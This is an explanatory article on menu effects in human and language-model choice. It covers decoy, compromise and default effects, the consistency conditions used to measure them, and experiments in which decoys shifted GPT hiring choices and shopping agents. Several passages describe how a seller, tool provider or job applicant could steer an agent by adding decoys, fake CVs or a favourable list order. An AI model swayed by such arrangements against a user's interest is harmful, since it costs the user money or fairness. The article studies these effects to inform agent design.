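# Menu effects in language model decisions and the design of agent action sets

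## What is a menu effect, and how is it measured?

A menu effect is a change in choice caused by what else is on a list of options or how the list is arranged, while the options being compared stay the same. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied these effects in people for half a century. They are now relevant to language models too, because a model working as an agent spends much of its time choosing from lists, usually written by someone else, of tools to call, products to order or answers to give.

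The standard example comes from Huber, Payne and Puto's *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982). They asked business students to choose between two cars. Car A had the better ride quality score (100 against 80) and Car B the better mileage (33 miles per gallon against 27). When the list held only these two, 44% of the students chose Car A. Adding a third car, with the same ride as Car A but only 24 miles per gallon, raised that share to 66%, even though students had no reason to prefer the third car to Car A and hardly any picked such options.

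A menu is the set of options that a chooser sees at one decision, together with their order, labels and descriptions. An agent's menu is also called its action set, and consists of the tools, actions or answers it may pick at a given step. In the example, Car A is the target, which is the option that the menu change helps. Car B is its competitor, and the third car is the decoy.

### Two conditions on choice probabilities

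To say that a menu changed a choice, one needs a statement of what no change would look like. The usual starting point is a rule that the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Give every option *i* a fixed positive strength v_i. The probability of choosing it is then its share of the total strength on the menu:

P(i) = v_i / Σ v_j

The sum runs over all the options on the menu. Dividing P(i) by P(k) for any two options cancels the sum and leaves v_i / v_k, so the odds between them do not depend on what else is on the menu. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Under IIA, a new option takes share from the existing options in proportion to the share each already had.

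Regularity is a weaker condition: adding an option never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. In symbols, if menu B contains everything in menu A and more, then P(x; A) ≥ P(x; B) for every x in A. A newcomer may take all its share from one rival and none from another, and regularity still holds. Luce's rule implies regularity, since a new option can only enlarge the sum under the fraction. The reverse does not follow. (The name IIA has other uses. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, give it to a consistency condition that has no logical connection with regularity. The constant-odds version is the one meant here.)

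A hypothetical example shows how the two conditions differ. A chooser picks X and Y 50% of the time each, and then a third option, Z, is added to the menu. The table shows three possible results and the change in log-odds for each. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities, measured in nats.

| Shares of X / Y / Z | Odds of X to Y | Change in log-odds | IIA | Regularity |
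|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 / 45 / 10 | 1 to 1 | 0 | holds | holds |
| 50 / 30 / 20 | 5 to 3 | 0.51 nats | fails | holds |
| 65 / 33 / 2 | about 2 to 1 | 0.68 nats | fails | fails |

Luce's rule fits the top row exactly, with strengths of 1, 1 and about 0.22. In the middle row, Z's whole share comes from Y. In the bottom row, adding an option that is almost never chosen raises X's share by 15 points, which no set of fixed strengths can produce.

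Which effect a result shows depends on how Z compares with X and Y, as well as on the shares. The bottom row shows an attraction effect if Z is a decoy, meaning that it is worse than X in every respect (or equal in one and worse in the others, like the third car) but not worse than Y in every respect. People choose X, the target, more often when the list includes such a decoy. If Z resembles Y, the middle row shows a similarity effect, in which an added option takes share mainly from the option it resembles. If Z is an extreme option that leaves X between Y and Z, the middle row shows a compromise effect, in which X gains on Y by becoming the middle choice.

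A default effect can occur without a third option. For example, pre-selecting X on a menu of X and Y might move the split from 50/50 to 70/30. If X gains only because it moved to the top of the list, that is a position effect. Tests of IIA and regularity cannot detect either effect, because they compare menus with different options. A violation of IIA or regularity does not prove that the chooser made a mistake, since the other options on a menu can be informative.

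### The evidence from people

In 1977 Luce wrote that regularity was the one general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had disconfirmed. Huber and colleagues looked for a violation. They gave 153 students choices in six product categories, from beer to television sets, with two numerical attributes per option. The target's share rose above its no-decoy level in 18 of 24 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average. The increase for Car A is one of the larger results, and it comes from the 38 students who saw that version of the list. The size of the effect also depended on where the decoy was placed. Decoys that extended the range of the target's weak attribute (24 miles per gallon, in the case of the cars) added about 13 points to the target's share, while decoys that fell short on its strong attribute added 4.

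In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) showed the compromise effect by varying which products appeared together. Five calculators ranged from few functions and a low risk of repair to many functions and a high risk. One group of students saw the first three, another the middle three and another the last three, so the same calculator could be an end option in one menu and the middle option in another. The calculator with 16 functions was chosen by 26% of students when it was an end option and 48% when it was in the middle. Across five product categories and 372 students, an option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle.

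Two other findings from that study are relevant to agents. When students chose between calculator batteries, Simonson listed an extreme option that they could see but not pick. The option next to it still gained share, rising from 40% to 66% for one battery. He also reproduced the attraction effect and found it was stronger among students who expected to defend their choices in front of the class. He took this as support for the idea that people under uncertainty choose what they can most easily justify, and it is easy to justify an option by saying it is better than another one.

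The similarity effect is older. In Amos Tversky's 1972 theory, elimination by aspects, which Kohli and Jedidi quote him summarizing, the chooser picks an aspect at random, with weightier aspects more likely, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. Suppose that X alone has one aspect, that Y and Z share another, and that the two aspects weigh the same. X then wins half the time, and Y and Z split the other half. Adding Z therefore lowers Y's chance of being chosen without changing X's, which breaks IIA but not regularity. According to Trueblood and colleagues (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, Tversky's own small tests found the effect in all eight participants when they chose between gambles, in six of eight when they chose between candidates, and in only three of eight when they judged visual stimuli.

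The attraction effect became a textbook finding, but later studies often failed to reproduce it. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, ran 19 studies with products that people could taste, see or recognise, and found no attraction effect in any of them. They then held the options constant and changed only the display. A decoy raised the share of people choosing a risky gamble from 14% to 28% when the chances of winning were printed as numbers, but only from 24% to 26% when they were drawn as slices of a wheel. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reported 91 attempts to produce the effect, of which 11 worked reliably. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions substantially reduced the effect.

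A decoy sometimes makes people less likely to choose the option it resembles. When Frederick and colleagues let people taste normal cherry, normal grape and watered-down grape Kool-Aid, the weak grape seemed to put them off grape (its share fell from 53% to 39%, just short of statistical significance). Liu and Trueblood, in *The Effect of Preference Learning on Context Effects in Multi-alternative, Multi-attribute Choice*, found that both the attraction and the compromise effect reversed when online workers chose between counting jobs of different length and difficulty. Unlike the drinks, those jobs were described by numerical attributes, so numerical attributes do not guarantee the standard result.

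*A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the effect renewed but qualified support. In this online experiment, 1,996 people saw menus of three options in 24 combinations of display format, layout and order. The attraction effect appeared in 23 of the combinations, and people typically picked the target about one and a half times as often as the competitor. The effect was weaker with bar graphs than with numbers, but it did not vanish. However, some of the products came from an earlier study in which they had already shown strong effects. For the three new products, the effect reached significance in only 11 of the 24 combinations.

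Effects measured in real shops are much smaller. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases at a British grocery chain. They compared pairs of popular wines in stores where one or the other was better than the average of the remaining bottles, and found that preference shifted by roughly 1%. This figure may understate the effect of a deliberate arrangement, because they had to infer what was on the shelf from each day's sales, and the average of the other bottles is a crude substitute for a single well-placed decoy. Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, reviewed 460 tests of 15 such effects and concluded that the attraction and compromise effects have the best support, but that most experiments still use hypothetical choices.

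So the attraction effect in people is real but conditional, and it is most reliable when a few options are shown side by side with numerical attributes. Many of the menus given to language models have this format, which is a reason to test models for decoy effects, though the results may differ from those in people.

### How a menu reaches a language model

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It draws one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's choice is part of the text it writes. In the simplest case, a user lists three laptops labeled A, B and C in the prompt, and the model writes "B".

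An agent is a model that a surrounding program runs in a loop. At each step, the program assembles a prompt from the instructions, the task history and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a specification of the inputs it accepts and a tool description, which explains in ordinary text what the tool does. The model then writes a tool call, which is structured text containing the name of one tool and its inputs. The program executes the call, adds the result to the prompt and starts the next step. In most set-ups, the model may also answer in plain words, ask the user a question or stop, so the action set is often wider than the list of tools.

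A tool's provider usually writes its description. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that lets outside servers offer tools to an agent. The agent's program requests a list of tools from each connected server and typically puts the returned names, descriptions and input specifications into the prompt. Several parties who do not know of one another can therefore write parts of the same menu, which also lists the developer's own tools in the same format.

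A model converts its internal scores to probabilities by exponentiating the score of every possible token and dividing each result by their sum. This is Luce's rule with v_i = exp(score_i), but it does not guarantee IIA because the strengths v_i are not fixed. The model computes the scores from the entire prompt, so adding a third option can raise or lower the score of either of the other two.

### Reading a model's choice probabilities

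A tester can measure how likely a model is to pick each option in two ways. If the model answers with a single letter and its provider discloses token probabilities, the tester can read the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" from a single query. This works badly for models that reason at length before they answer. Once the reasoning has favoured B, the token "B" has a probability close to 1, and that figure describes only that one passage of reasoning. The second method, repeated sampling, is to send the same prompt many times and count the answers. It works for any model and for tool calls as well as letters, but it costs more and the counts are noisy.

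Sampling noise is easy to underestimate. If a model picks X with a probability of 50%, its observed share over 100 independent runs has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The difference between two menus with 100 runs each has a standard error of about 7 points, so even an effect as large as the 9-point average in the original decoy experiment would be hard to distinguish from noise. Running an identical menu in two separate batches shows directly how much the shares can differ by chance. A change of menu counts as an effect only if it shifts the share by more than that.

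Shares can also hide an effect. A shift of 0.5 nats in log-odds raises an option's share from 50% to 62%, but from 99% only to 99.4%. A decoy may therefore shift the log-odds equally in both cases but seem to do nothing when the model already strongly favours one option. Measuring in log-odds makes the two cases comparable, and using options that start near an even split makes the shift visible in the shares. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, also needs to stay fixed, because halving it doubles every difference in log-odds for one-token answers.

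Adding a third option also lengthens the prompt and may change the positions of the other options. If Z goes at the top, X moves from first to second, and a model that tends to pick options near the top of a list will pick X less often, whatever Z is. Trueblood and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining the effects with two menus of three, one with a decoy near X and one with a decoy near Y. They count an attraction effect when each option is chosen more often with its own decoy than with the other option's. Both menus have the same length, but testing regularity still requires the menu of two.

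To control for order, testers can show the options in every order and compare the results. Three options have six orders. Averaging over them removes any advantage an option gets from its place in the list, but the separate results are worth keeping. Hasan and colleagues found the weakest attraction effects when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy. They also describe a reanalysis of an experiment in which people picked the largest of three rectangles. Three of the six orders gave a strong attraction effect, two gave a strong reversal, and one gave little or no effect. A tester who had used a single order could have reported any of these. Ten tools have more than 3.6 million orders, so for longer menus testers have to draw orders at random or rotate the list until each option has appeared once in each place. Rotation takes fewer trials, but it leaves almost every option next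 to the same neighbours throughout.

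## When is it a mistake to let the menu change the choice?

The usual case against menu effects rests on the contraction condition, under which a chooser who picks an option from a menu should pick it again when some of the other options are removed. Economists also call this Chernoff's condition or condition α. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, count it among the weakest consistency conditions in the literature, meaning that it restricts a chooser very little.

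Let c(B) be the option that the chooser takes from menu B. If the chooser always makes the same choice from the same menu, regularity requires only that c(A) = c(B) whenever menu A is a subset of B that contains c(B).

Anyone who has a fixed ranking and takes the highest-ranked option available meets the contraction condition. Conversely, if a chooser picks exactly one option from every possible menu and meets the condition, their choices follow a fixed ranking. The ranking places X above Y if the chooser takes X from a menu of just those two. This could fail only if the pairs formed a cycle, with X chosen over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. But the chooser must take one option from the menu of all three, and by the contraction condition they must also choose that option over each of the other two in a pair. A cycle makes this impossible because each option loses to one of the others.

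### What a menu-writer can do to an inconsistent chooser

Suppose an agent chooses X from a menu of X and Y, but chooses Y when Z is added. A seller who earns more from Y can then make the agent switch by listing Z, without improving Y, lowering its price, or selling any Z. If X is worth $10 more to the user than Y, net of price, the user loses $10 each time the agent switches.

A chooser who meets the consistency condition is harder to influence through the menu. If the chooser would pick X, adding Z can only change the choice to Z, and only if the chooser ranks Z above X. Removing options other than X has no effect. Whoever writes the menu can still change the choice by leaving X off it.

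Like IIA and regularity, the contraction condition does not cover defaults or order. The corresponding requirement is that the same options should lead to the same choice, regardless of their order or which one is the default. If an agent violates this requirement, whoever writes the menu can steer the agent by preselecting an option or swapping two lines.

### The restaurant and the last apple

The best-known reply comes from a 1957 book by Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. As Bhattacharyya and colleagues retell it, a customer in an unfamiliar restaurant is offered steak or fish and orders fish. The waiter comes back to say that the menu left out frog's legs and fried snails by mistake, and the customer switches to steak. This breaks the contraction condition, since the customer chooses steak from the four dishes but fish when only steak and fish are offered.

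The customer has a good reason, however. Only a good restaurant can be trusted with a steak, and in this customer's experience only good restaurants serve frog's legs and snails. Suppose the customer values a good steak at 10, fish at 6 and a bad steak at 0, and at first gives the restaurant a 50% chance of being good. Steak is then worth 5 on average, less than fish. If the news about the frog's legs raises that chance to 90%, steak is worth 9 on average. The customer ranks the three possible meals the same way throughout.

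*Lemon Tart or Ice Cream?* paraphrases an anecdote about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser that has the same structure but no good reason for the switch. Morgenbesser was offered apple pie or lemon tart and ordered the tart. When the waiter returned to say there was also ice cream, Morgenbesser switched to apple pie. The story is a joke because ice cream on the menu is no evidence about the pie.

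The economist Amartya Sen built a broader argument on cases like the restaurant. In one of them, a person accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea but would stay at home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain this by separating the items on the menu from their consequences. "Tea" could mean tea in a house where people take cocaine or tea in a house where they do not. The person prefers staying at home to the first, but prefers the second to staying at home. The offer of cocaine rules out the second, so the person stays at home.

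In another of Sen's cases, a polite dinner guest would like an apple but takes nothing when only one is left in the basket. If there are two, the guest takes one. The second apple gives no information about the quality of the first, but it lets the guest take an apple without taking the last one, which the guest cares about. Bhattacharyya and colleagues call this a menu-dependent criterion, as opposed to menu-based information. In "Maximization and the Act of Choice" (1997), Sen added cases in which it matters who does the choosing. For example, a guest at a garden party may be delighted if the host assigns them the most comfortable chair, but refuse to rush for it.

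In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking outside them, for example at the chooser's objectives, values or norms. One response is to keep the contraction condition and describe the options more fully. Bossert and Suzumura list the options that a norm forbids on each menu, and require only that the chooser pick the best of the rest. This excludes the last apple, so the guest's behaviour fits a stable ranking.

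This works, but it can make any pattern of choices consistent. Morgenbesser's order is also consistent if "pie when there is ice cream" counts as a different dessert from "pie when there is none". Someone has to decide which differences matter, and the choices alone don't determine that. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who propose their own solution, accept that it does not refute Sen's main point. When an agent chooses on a user's behalf, the relevant objectives are the user's, so the agent needs a reason the user would accept for switching from X to Y.

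### Middle options and defaults as evidence

Some menu effects in people may be sound inferences, like the one in the restaurant example. *A Rational Reconstruction of the Compromise Effect* (Wernerfelt, 1995) proposes this explanation for people's tendency to pick the middle product. Shoppers often do not know exactly what they need, but have a better idea of how their needs compare with other people's. A hiker may not know how many litres a rucksack should hold, but may know that they pack about as much as most hikers do. If shops stock what their customers need, 40 litres is a sensible guess in a shop that sells rucksacks of 30, 40 and 50 litres, and 50 is a sensible guess in one that sells 40, 50 and 60. The hiker's choice between 40 and 50 flips without any mistake on the hiker's part, as choices flipped in Simonson's calculator experiment.

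Kamenica (2008) builds a market model of this idea in *Contextual Inference in Markets*. A shopper who sees the full product line, and knows where their own tastes rank among everyone's, can work out which product suits them. If some products are too costly to launch, the shorter line is less informative and the shopper must rely on prior beliefs. Choices from the short and long menus can therefore conflict. Uninformed shoppers also have a reason to like short menus in this model. Firms launch the most popular varieties first, so a random pick from a short line is more likely to suit them. In *Why we like middle options, small menus*, the economist Robin Hanson says he expects the model to explain a lot of consumer behaviour.

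In the same model, a seller can exploit this inference by adding what Kamenica calls a premium loss leader, an expensive product of needlessly high quality that is unprofitable on its own but increases demand for the seller's other products. In the rucksack shop, that would be a 90-litre rucksack that makes the 60-litre one look moderate.

Inference explains only part of the effect in people. Zettelmeyer, Prelec and Wernerfelt (1997), in *The Role of Inference in Context Effects*, asked participants where they thought the available products lay on a line running from low price and quality to high. They calculated that these beliefs alone would produce a context effect two-thirds as large as the average effect they observed. Inference cannot easily explain the remaining third, or the decoy effects that some experiments find when people pick the largest of three rectangles, since a third rectangle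 is no evidence about the size of the other two.

An added option can also help by drawing attention to something the chooser had overlooked. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (Li, Tang and Zhang, 2026) models a chooser who has a fixed ranking but considers only some of the options, and for whom noticing one option can bring another to mind. Suppose that a shopper prefers Y to X but notices Y only half the time. If the shopper always notices Z, and Z reminds them of Y, adding Z raises Y's share from 50% to 100%. This violates regularity, but the shopper now always gets the product they prefer. The effect is less benign when several good options are easy to overlook and the menu-writer decides which one the chooser is reminded of.

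Defaults can be evidence too. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, ran four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. They concluded that default effects arise partly because a default can reveal what policymakers think people should do. Someone who knows little about pensions and trusts whoever designed the scheme therefore has a reason to keep the default. But *Framing the Default* lists two other common explanations. Keeping the default takes less effort, and people tend to leave things as they are. Neither explanation gives the chooser a reason to think the default is better.

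### A test for menu effects

These cases suggest a way to tell a justified change of choice from a mistake. Suppose that an agent is unsure whether X or Y is better for the user, and sees a menu M that favours Y, perhaps because Y is pre-selected or has a decoy beside it. By Bayes' rule, the odds should change as follows:

odds that Y is better, given M = prior odds × P(M if Y is better) / P(M if X is better)

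The fraction on the right measures the menu's value as evidence, which depends on who composed the menu. If that person knew nothing relevant, or would have promoted Y regardless of what they knew, they were equally likely to produce M in both cases, and the fraction is 1. If they knew which option was better and wanted the user to have it, the fraction is above 1. It can fall below 1 if, for example, a seller promotes the products that would not sell on their merits.

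The arrangement of a menu is usually no reason to change the choice unless whoever composed the menu knew something relevant that the chooser did not, and has interests that match the user's. Facts that the agent can check, such as a price or a warranty, count regardless of who supplies them.

**A default set by the user's employer.** An agent is booking a work trip, and the company's travel tool pre-selects a refundable fare. The company probably knows how often its meetings move and what its insurance covers, and it and the employee both want the trip to go smoothly. If the company pre-selects the better fare 80% of the time, the fraction is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and an agent that started at even odds should now be 80% confident that the default is better. That is a good reason to follow the default unless the agent already has stronger evidence for the other fare. If the employee's instructions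 had made the other fare a 20-to-1 favourite, it would still be a 5-to-1 favourite after the agent saw the default.

**A decoy added by a seller.** A seller wants the agent to choose laptop A over laptop B, so it lists a decoy that is slightly worse than A at the same price. However much the seller knows about laptops, it would have added the decoy whether or not A suited this user, so the agent should choose between A and B as if the decoy were not there. A similar listing from an unconnected seller would be better evidence, because it could show what such laptops normally cost.

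An agent might have three tools that convert currencies in the same way at the same price, and always call whichever is listed first. Reordering the list then changes its choice. An arbitrary order is no evidence of quality, but the user loses nothing, because the agent has to break the tie somehow. The habit becomes a problem if the tools are less alike than their descriptions suggest, or if a provider can arrange to be listed first. Taking the first tool is sensible if the developer sorted the list by past reliability.

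### Where the test gives no clear verdict

The restaurant is an awkward case for the test because its owner wants to sell dinners, which is not quite what the customer wants, yet the frog's legs are still good evidence. They are good evidence because a bad restaurant would struggle to serve them. If bad restaurants could list frog's legs and always claim to have just run out, the listing would soon be useless as evidence. Adding an item to an online list takes almost no effort, so an agent should usually give such additions less weight than the customer gives the frog's legs.

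A menu-writer's interests can also match the user's on one question and differ on another. An employer might pre-select a low pension contribution to protect its staff's take-home pay or, if it matches their contributions, to save itself money. Even a well-meaning expert chooses a default to suit most people, and it may not suit a particular user. *Beyond Standard Defaults* describes a partial remedy called a reason default, in which the menu-writer explains why an option is pre-selected and when another would be better. An agent could check that explanation against what it knows about the user. Disclosure alone is weaker evidence of good intentions, because a self-interested menu-writer also has a reason to disclose if, as the title of *Transparent by choice* reports, doing so proactively increases compliance with digital defaults.

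When several providers' tools share a list, the agent has no single menu-writer to assess and may not know who decided the order. A menu can be informative even when nobody composed it. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives* discusses a biology paper on animals whose choices seem to violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Such choices can resemble the best strategy, because the presence or absence of an option is a clue about the animal's surroundings.

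The test does not apply to cases like the last apple, because the right choice there depends on what the user values. An agent that books meeting rooms might leave the last free room for others, and whether that is right depends on the user's wishes and the office's rules.

In experiments on language models, a prompt that lists three products often doesn't include who chose them or why. A shift in the model's choices could then reflect a reasonable guess about the unknown menu-writer, or it could be an error. Experimenters can distinguish the two by varying the stated origin of the menu. If a model follows a default just as often when told that a coin toss determined it as when told that the user's employer chose it, the model is not treating the default as advice.

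## Do decoys and middle options sway language models?

In the few experiments that tested for it, decoys swayed language models from 2023 and 2024 much as they sway people. Almost nobody has published a decoy test on a current model, so it is mostly unknown whether decoys sway those too. There is even less evidence on middle options.

In the most detailed experiment, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024, *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*) asked two OpenAI models to choose one job candidate from a short list. The models, versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old.

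### The nurse vacancy

In one version of the task, the model had to hire a nurse. Valkanova and Yordanov told it to act as an experienced and fair recruiter and that clinical decision-making and patient care were equally important for the job. The candidates differed only in their years of experience.

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
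| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The target and the competitor are mirror images, so a recruiter who gives both skills equal weight has no reason to prefer either. The decoy has a year less than the target in both skills, but two years more patient care than the competitor. The model saw either the first two candidates or all three, labeled with letters, and had to answer with a single letter.

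The measure of the effect was how much the target's share rose when the decoy was added to the list. This measure is strict because any such rise violates regularity, not only IIA. A rise is also hard to defend as a sensible inference, because the prompt already states how much each skill matters and a third person's experience is no evidence about the other two.

Both models tended to choose certain letters and list positions, so Valkanova and Yordanov used all six orders of the candidates and combined the results. For GPT-3.5, they averaged the token probabilities that OpenAI disclosed. For GPT-4, they had to sample, drawing 100 answers per order, or 600 in total, which keeps the standard error of a share to at most about 2 percentage points.

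The order of the options made a large difference. For a given order, GPT-4 often picked the target in nearly all or nearly none of the 100 answers. When the nurse list ran decoy, competitor, target, it almost always chose the target, but it almost never did in the matching list without the decoy. A swing that large in one order moves the average over six orders by about 17 percentage points, even if nothing changes in the other five. A rise in GPT-4's average can therefore come from large changes in just a few orders.

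A preference for certain positions alone cannot produce the rise in the target's share. If a model chose only by position, the target's share, averaged over the orders, would fall from a half with two candidates to a third with three.

Valkanova and Yordanov repeated the test for five other occupations: full-stack developer, welder, mechanical engineer, social psychologist and house cleaner. With GPT-3.5, the decoy raised the target's share in all six occupations. With GPT-4, it raised the share significantly in five (each p < .01) but had no significant effect for the mechanical engineer. The average effect was larger with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5.

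With 600 answers per menu, a share has to move by roughly 4 to 7 points to pass that significance test, depending on where it starts, so the five effects in GPT-4 were not trivial. But the test only rules out chance in the sampling of answers to these particular prompts, and a reworded vacancy might give a different result. Some of the shares were also far from 50% without a decoy, although the two candidates were supposed to be evenly matched. This may be because the prompts always listed the two qualifications in the same order.

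### Where the decoy stands

Valkanova and Yordanov then varied the third candidate's qualifications. For the nurse, they tried every combination of one to eight years in each skill. For the mechanical engineer and the social psychologist, one of the two qualifications was a degree, with five levels from a certificate to a postdoc.

A third candidate helped whichever candidate it was a decoy for, the target or the competitor, and changed little if it was worse than both. This is better evidence than the original comparison because it addresses another explanation, that models might choose differently from three candidates than from two, for instance by paying less attention to place. A general effect of that kind would not switch between the target and the competitor depending on which was clearly better than the third candidate.

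The map also explains the null result. In the first test, the target for the engineering job had a PhD and three years of experience with design software, the competitor had a bachelor's degree and six years, and the decoy had a master's and two years. GPT-4 did not react to this decoy, but the target's share rose significantly when the decoy also had a PhD. When one of the qualifications was a degree, the effect was generally strongest if the decoy and target held the same degree. When both qualifications were measured in years, it was strongest if the decoy was worse than the target on both. The pattern for degrees resembles the one in the original car experiment, where the best decoys matched the target on its strong attribute. Finding no effect with one decoy is therefore weak evidence about other decoys.

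More positions worked as decoys in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, and the size of the effect varied more, which is the opposite of what one might hope from a more capable model. Among the British wine buyers Devine and colleagues studied, by contrast, frequent buyers showed far less bias than occasional buyers. However, two models from one company are too few to establish a trend across models.

Some of the third candidates could not be hired. Every vacancy required a valid work permit, and Valkanova and Yordanov withheld the permit from candidates who outclassed the target. For example, a nurse with four years of clinical decision-making and seven of patient care, but no permit, is better than the target in both skills and better than the competitor in only one. Psychologists call such an option a phantom decoy. Phantom decoys also tended to raise the target's share, though less consistently than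 ordinary decoys did. Simonson saw a similar result when students could see an extreme calculator battery but not choose it. A sold-out product on a shopping site could have the same effect.

### Gender and warnings

Another variation gave the candidates genders by replacing "their" with "his" or "her" in the prompts. The target and the competitor always had opposite genders, and the decoy could have either. With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target significantly more when the two shared a gender. In two occupations, a male decoy lowered the chances of a female target who was better qualified than he was. With GPT-4, the decoy's gender made no significant difference on average, although it seemed to matter in half of the occupations.

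Valkanova and Yordanov propose that a decoy works best when it is easy to compare with the target, and that even an irrelevant similarity makes comparison easier. If they are right, a hiring tool could treat men and women differently because of who else is on the shortlist, and an audit that scored each candidate separately would miss this.

They also tried to reduce the effect by placing a long warning before the vacancy. It explained ordinary and phantom decoys, gave an example and recommended precautions such as comparing the candidates in pairs, ignoring anyone worse than another candidate on all relevant qualifications, and taking time over the decision. On average the warning made no significant difference to either model. With GPT-4 it reduced or reversed the effect for the house cleaner and the social psychologist, and slightly increased it for other jobs. Replacing the short, one-sentence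 description of the recruiter's role with a paragraph about fairness did not help significantly either.

This failure is limited evidence about current models, because the tested models had to reply immediately with one letter and could not write out the pairwise comparisons that the warning recommended. A model that reasons before it answers could follow the advice, or it could choose the target because "better than C" is an easy justification to write down, as Simonson's students seem to have done. Valkanova and Yordanov did not test step-by-step reasoning, so their results do not favour either possibility.

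Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could create a decoy by submitting a fake, slightly weaker CV together with the real one. A decoy can also arise by accident, when an applicant's old CV stays in the database next to the new one.

### The thin evidence on middle options

The best evidence of a compromise effect in a language model comes from the same map. When the third nurse had one year of experience in clinical decision-making and eight in patient care, the target, with three years and six years respectively, lay between two more extreme candidates. Valkanova and Yordanov report strong indications that GPT-4 chose the target more often in this case, and weaker indications for GPT-3.5. They had not designed the experiment to measure this effect and did not test it separately for significance.

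They also found that the target's share dropped markedly when the third candidate was the most balanced of the three and not clearly worse than either of the others. They read this as the third candidate acting as a compromise, but the drop is weak evidence of a menu effect because any strong third candidate takes some share. Under Luce's rule, one as strong as the other two would cut the target's share from 50% to 33%. The prompt also asked for extensive expertise in both skills, which is a reason to prefer balanced candidates on any list.

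Evidence of an attraction effect cannot fill the gap, because a chooser can show one effect without the other. Suppose a recruiter gives each candidate a point for every rival they beat on each skill, then picks a candidate with probability proportional to their points. The table shows the points for three versions of the nurse menu.

| Third candidate | Target | Competitor | Third candidate's points |
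|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | – |
| Decoy (2 and 5 years) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Extreme candidate (1 and 8 years) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The decoy shifts the odds between target and competitor from 1 to 1 to 3 to 2, while the extreme candidate leaves them unchanged. The reason is that a middle candidate comes second on both skills, and two second places earn no more than a first and a last. Giving the skills unequal weights does not make the middle candidate the favourite, since whichever extreme candidate is best on the weightier skill then moves ahead. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) contains a general result of this kind. A rule that adds up an option's ranks across attributes can reproduce the attraction effect, but cannot make the middle option the most popular one. (The recruiter in the example still picks the target 50% of the time after the decoy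 joins, so the rise that Valkanova and Yordanov measured needs a stronger explanation than counting points.)

In the other source on compromise, a brief paper titled *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025) tested several GPT models for similarity, attraction, compromise and repulsion effects. Repulsion, which the watered-down grape drink seemed to produce, is the reverse of attraction. They report that the models consistently showed all four effects qualitatively, but with some differences from people in where each occurred. The models also remained sensitive to the other options when asked for suggestions or lists of pros and cons, which is closer to how people use them.

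Findings of both attraction and repulsion mean that an added option can make a model more or less likely to choose a similar one. Anyone writing a menu to exploit this would need to know which effect to expect. A qualitative finding also does not show whether the shifts are large enough to matter.

Any test of middle options has to separate the effect of an option's middle value from the effect of its position in the list. If a shop lists three products by price, the medium-priced one is also second on the page. A model that favours the middle of a list would therefore appear to favour compromises whenever the list is sorted. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found a "centrality bias" among the order effects in language models. Averaging over all six orders of three options, as in the hiring experiment, removes this problem.

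### Other early results

Before the hiring experiment, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) found decoy effects in language models. Their comparison of models before and after instruction tuning included choices between products with a price and a quality rating.

Decoys can distort ratings as well as choices. In another early experiment, people and language models rated the credibility of search results, some of which contained misinformation. The models tended to rate a piece of misinformation as more credible when a more conspicuous piece appeared alongside it. People did this too, but across fewer topics and conditions. Larger and newer models were better at telling credible information from misinformation, but they still showed this effect. Rating is a different task from choosing, so this result supports the hiring experiment only indirectly.

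Adding an option does not always help the existing option it resembles. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) found a similarity effect in a commercial classification model and rejected the attraction prediction. However, the added labels were only similar to an existing label, not clearly worse than it.

### From written answers to agents

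All of these models answered in text. An agent that shops on a website instead reads the page from a screenshot or its underlying code, moves between products over several steps, and clicks on one. A bias that appears in a one-letter answer could disappear in this setting, for example if the agent never views the decoy and the target together.

Kevin Bösch tested the decoy effect on computer control agents in a 2025 paper. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), by Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues including Bösch, reports that the decoy effect systematically influenced which products those agents chose. It describes this result as initial evidence that effects seen in text can persist when a model operates a graphical interface. The 2026 experiment tested defaults and social cues on six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It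 could not have tested decoys because the shop offered only two products in each category.

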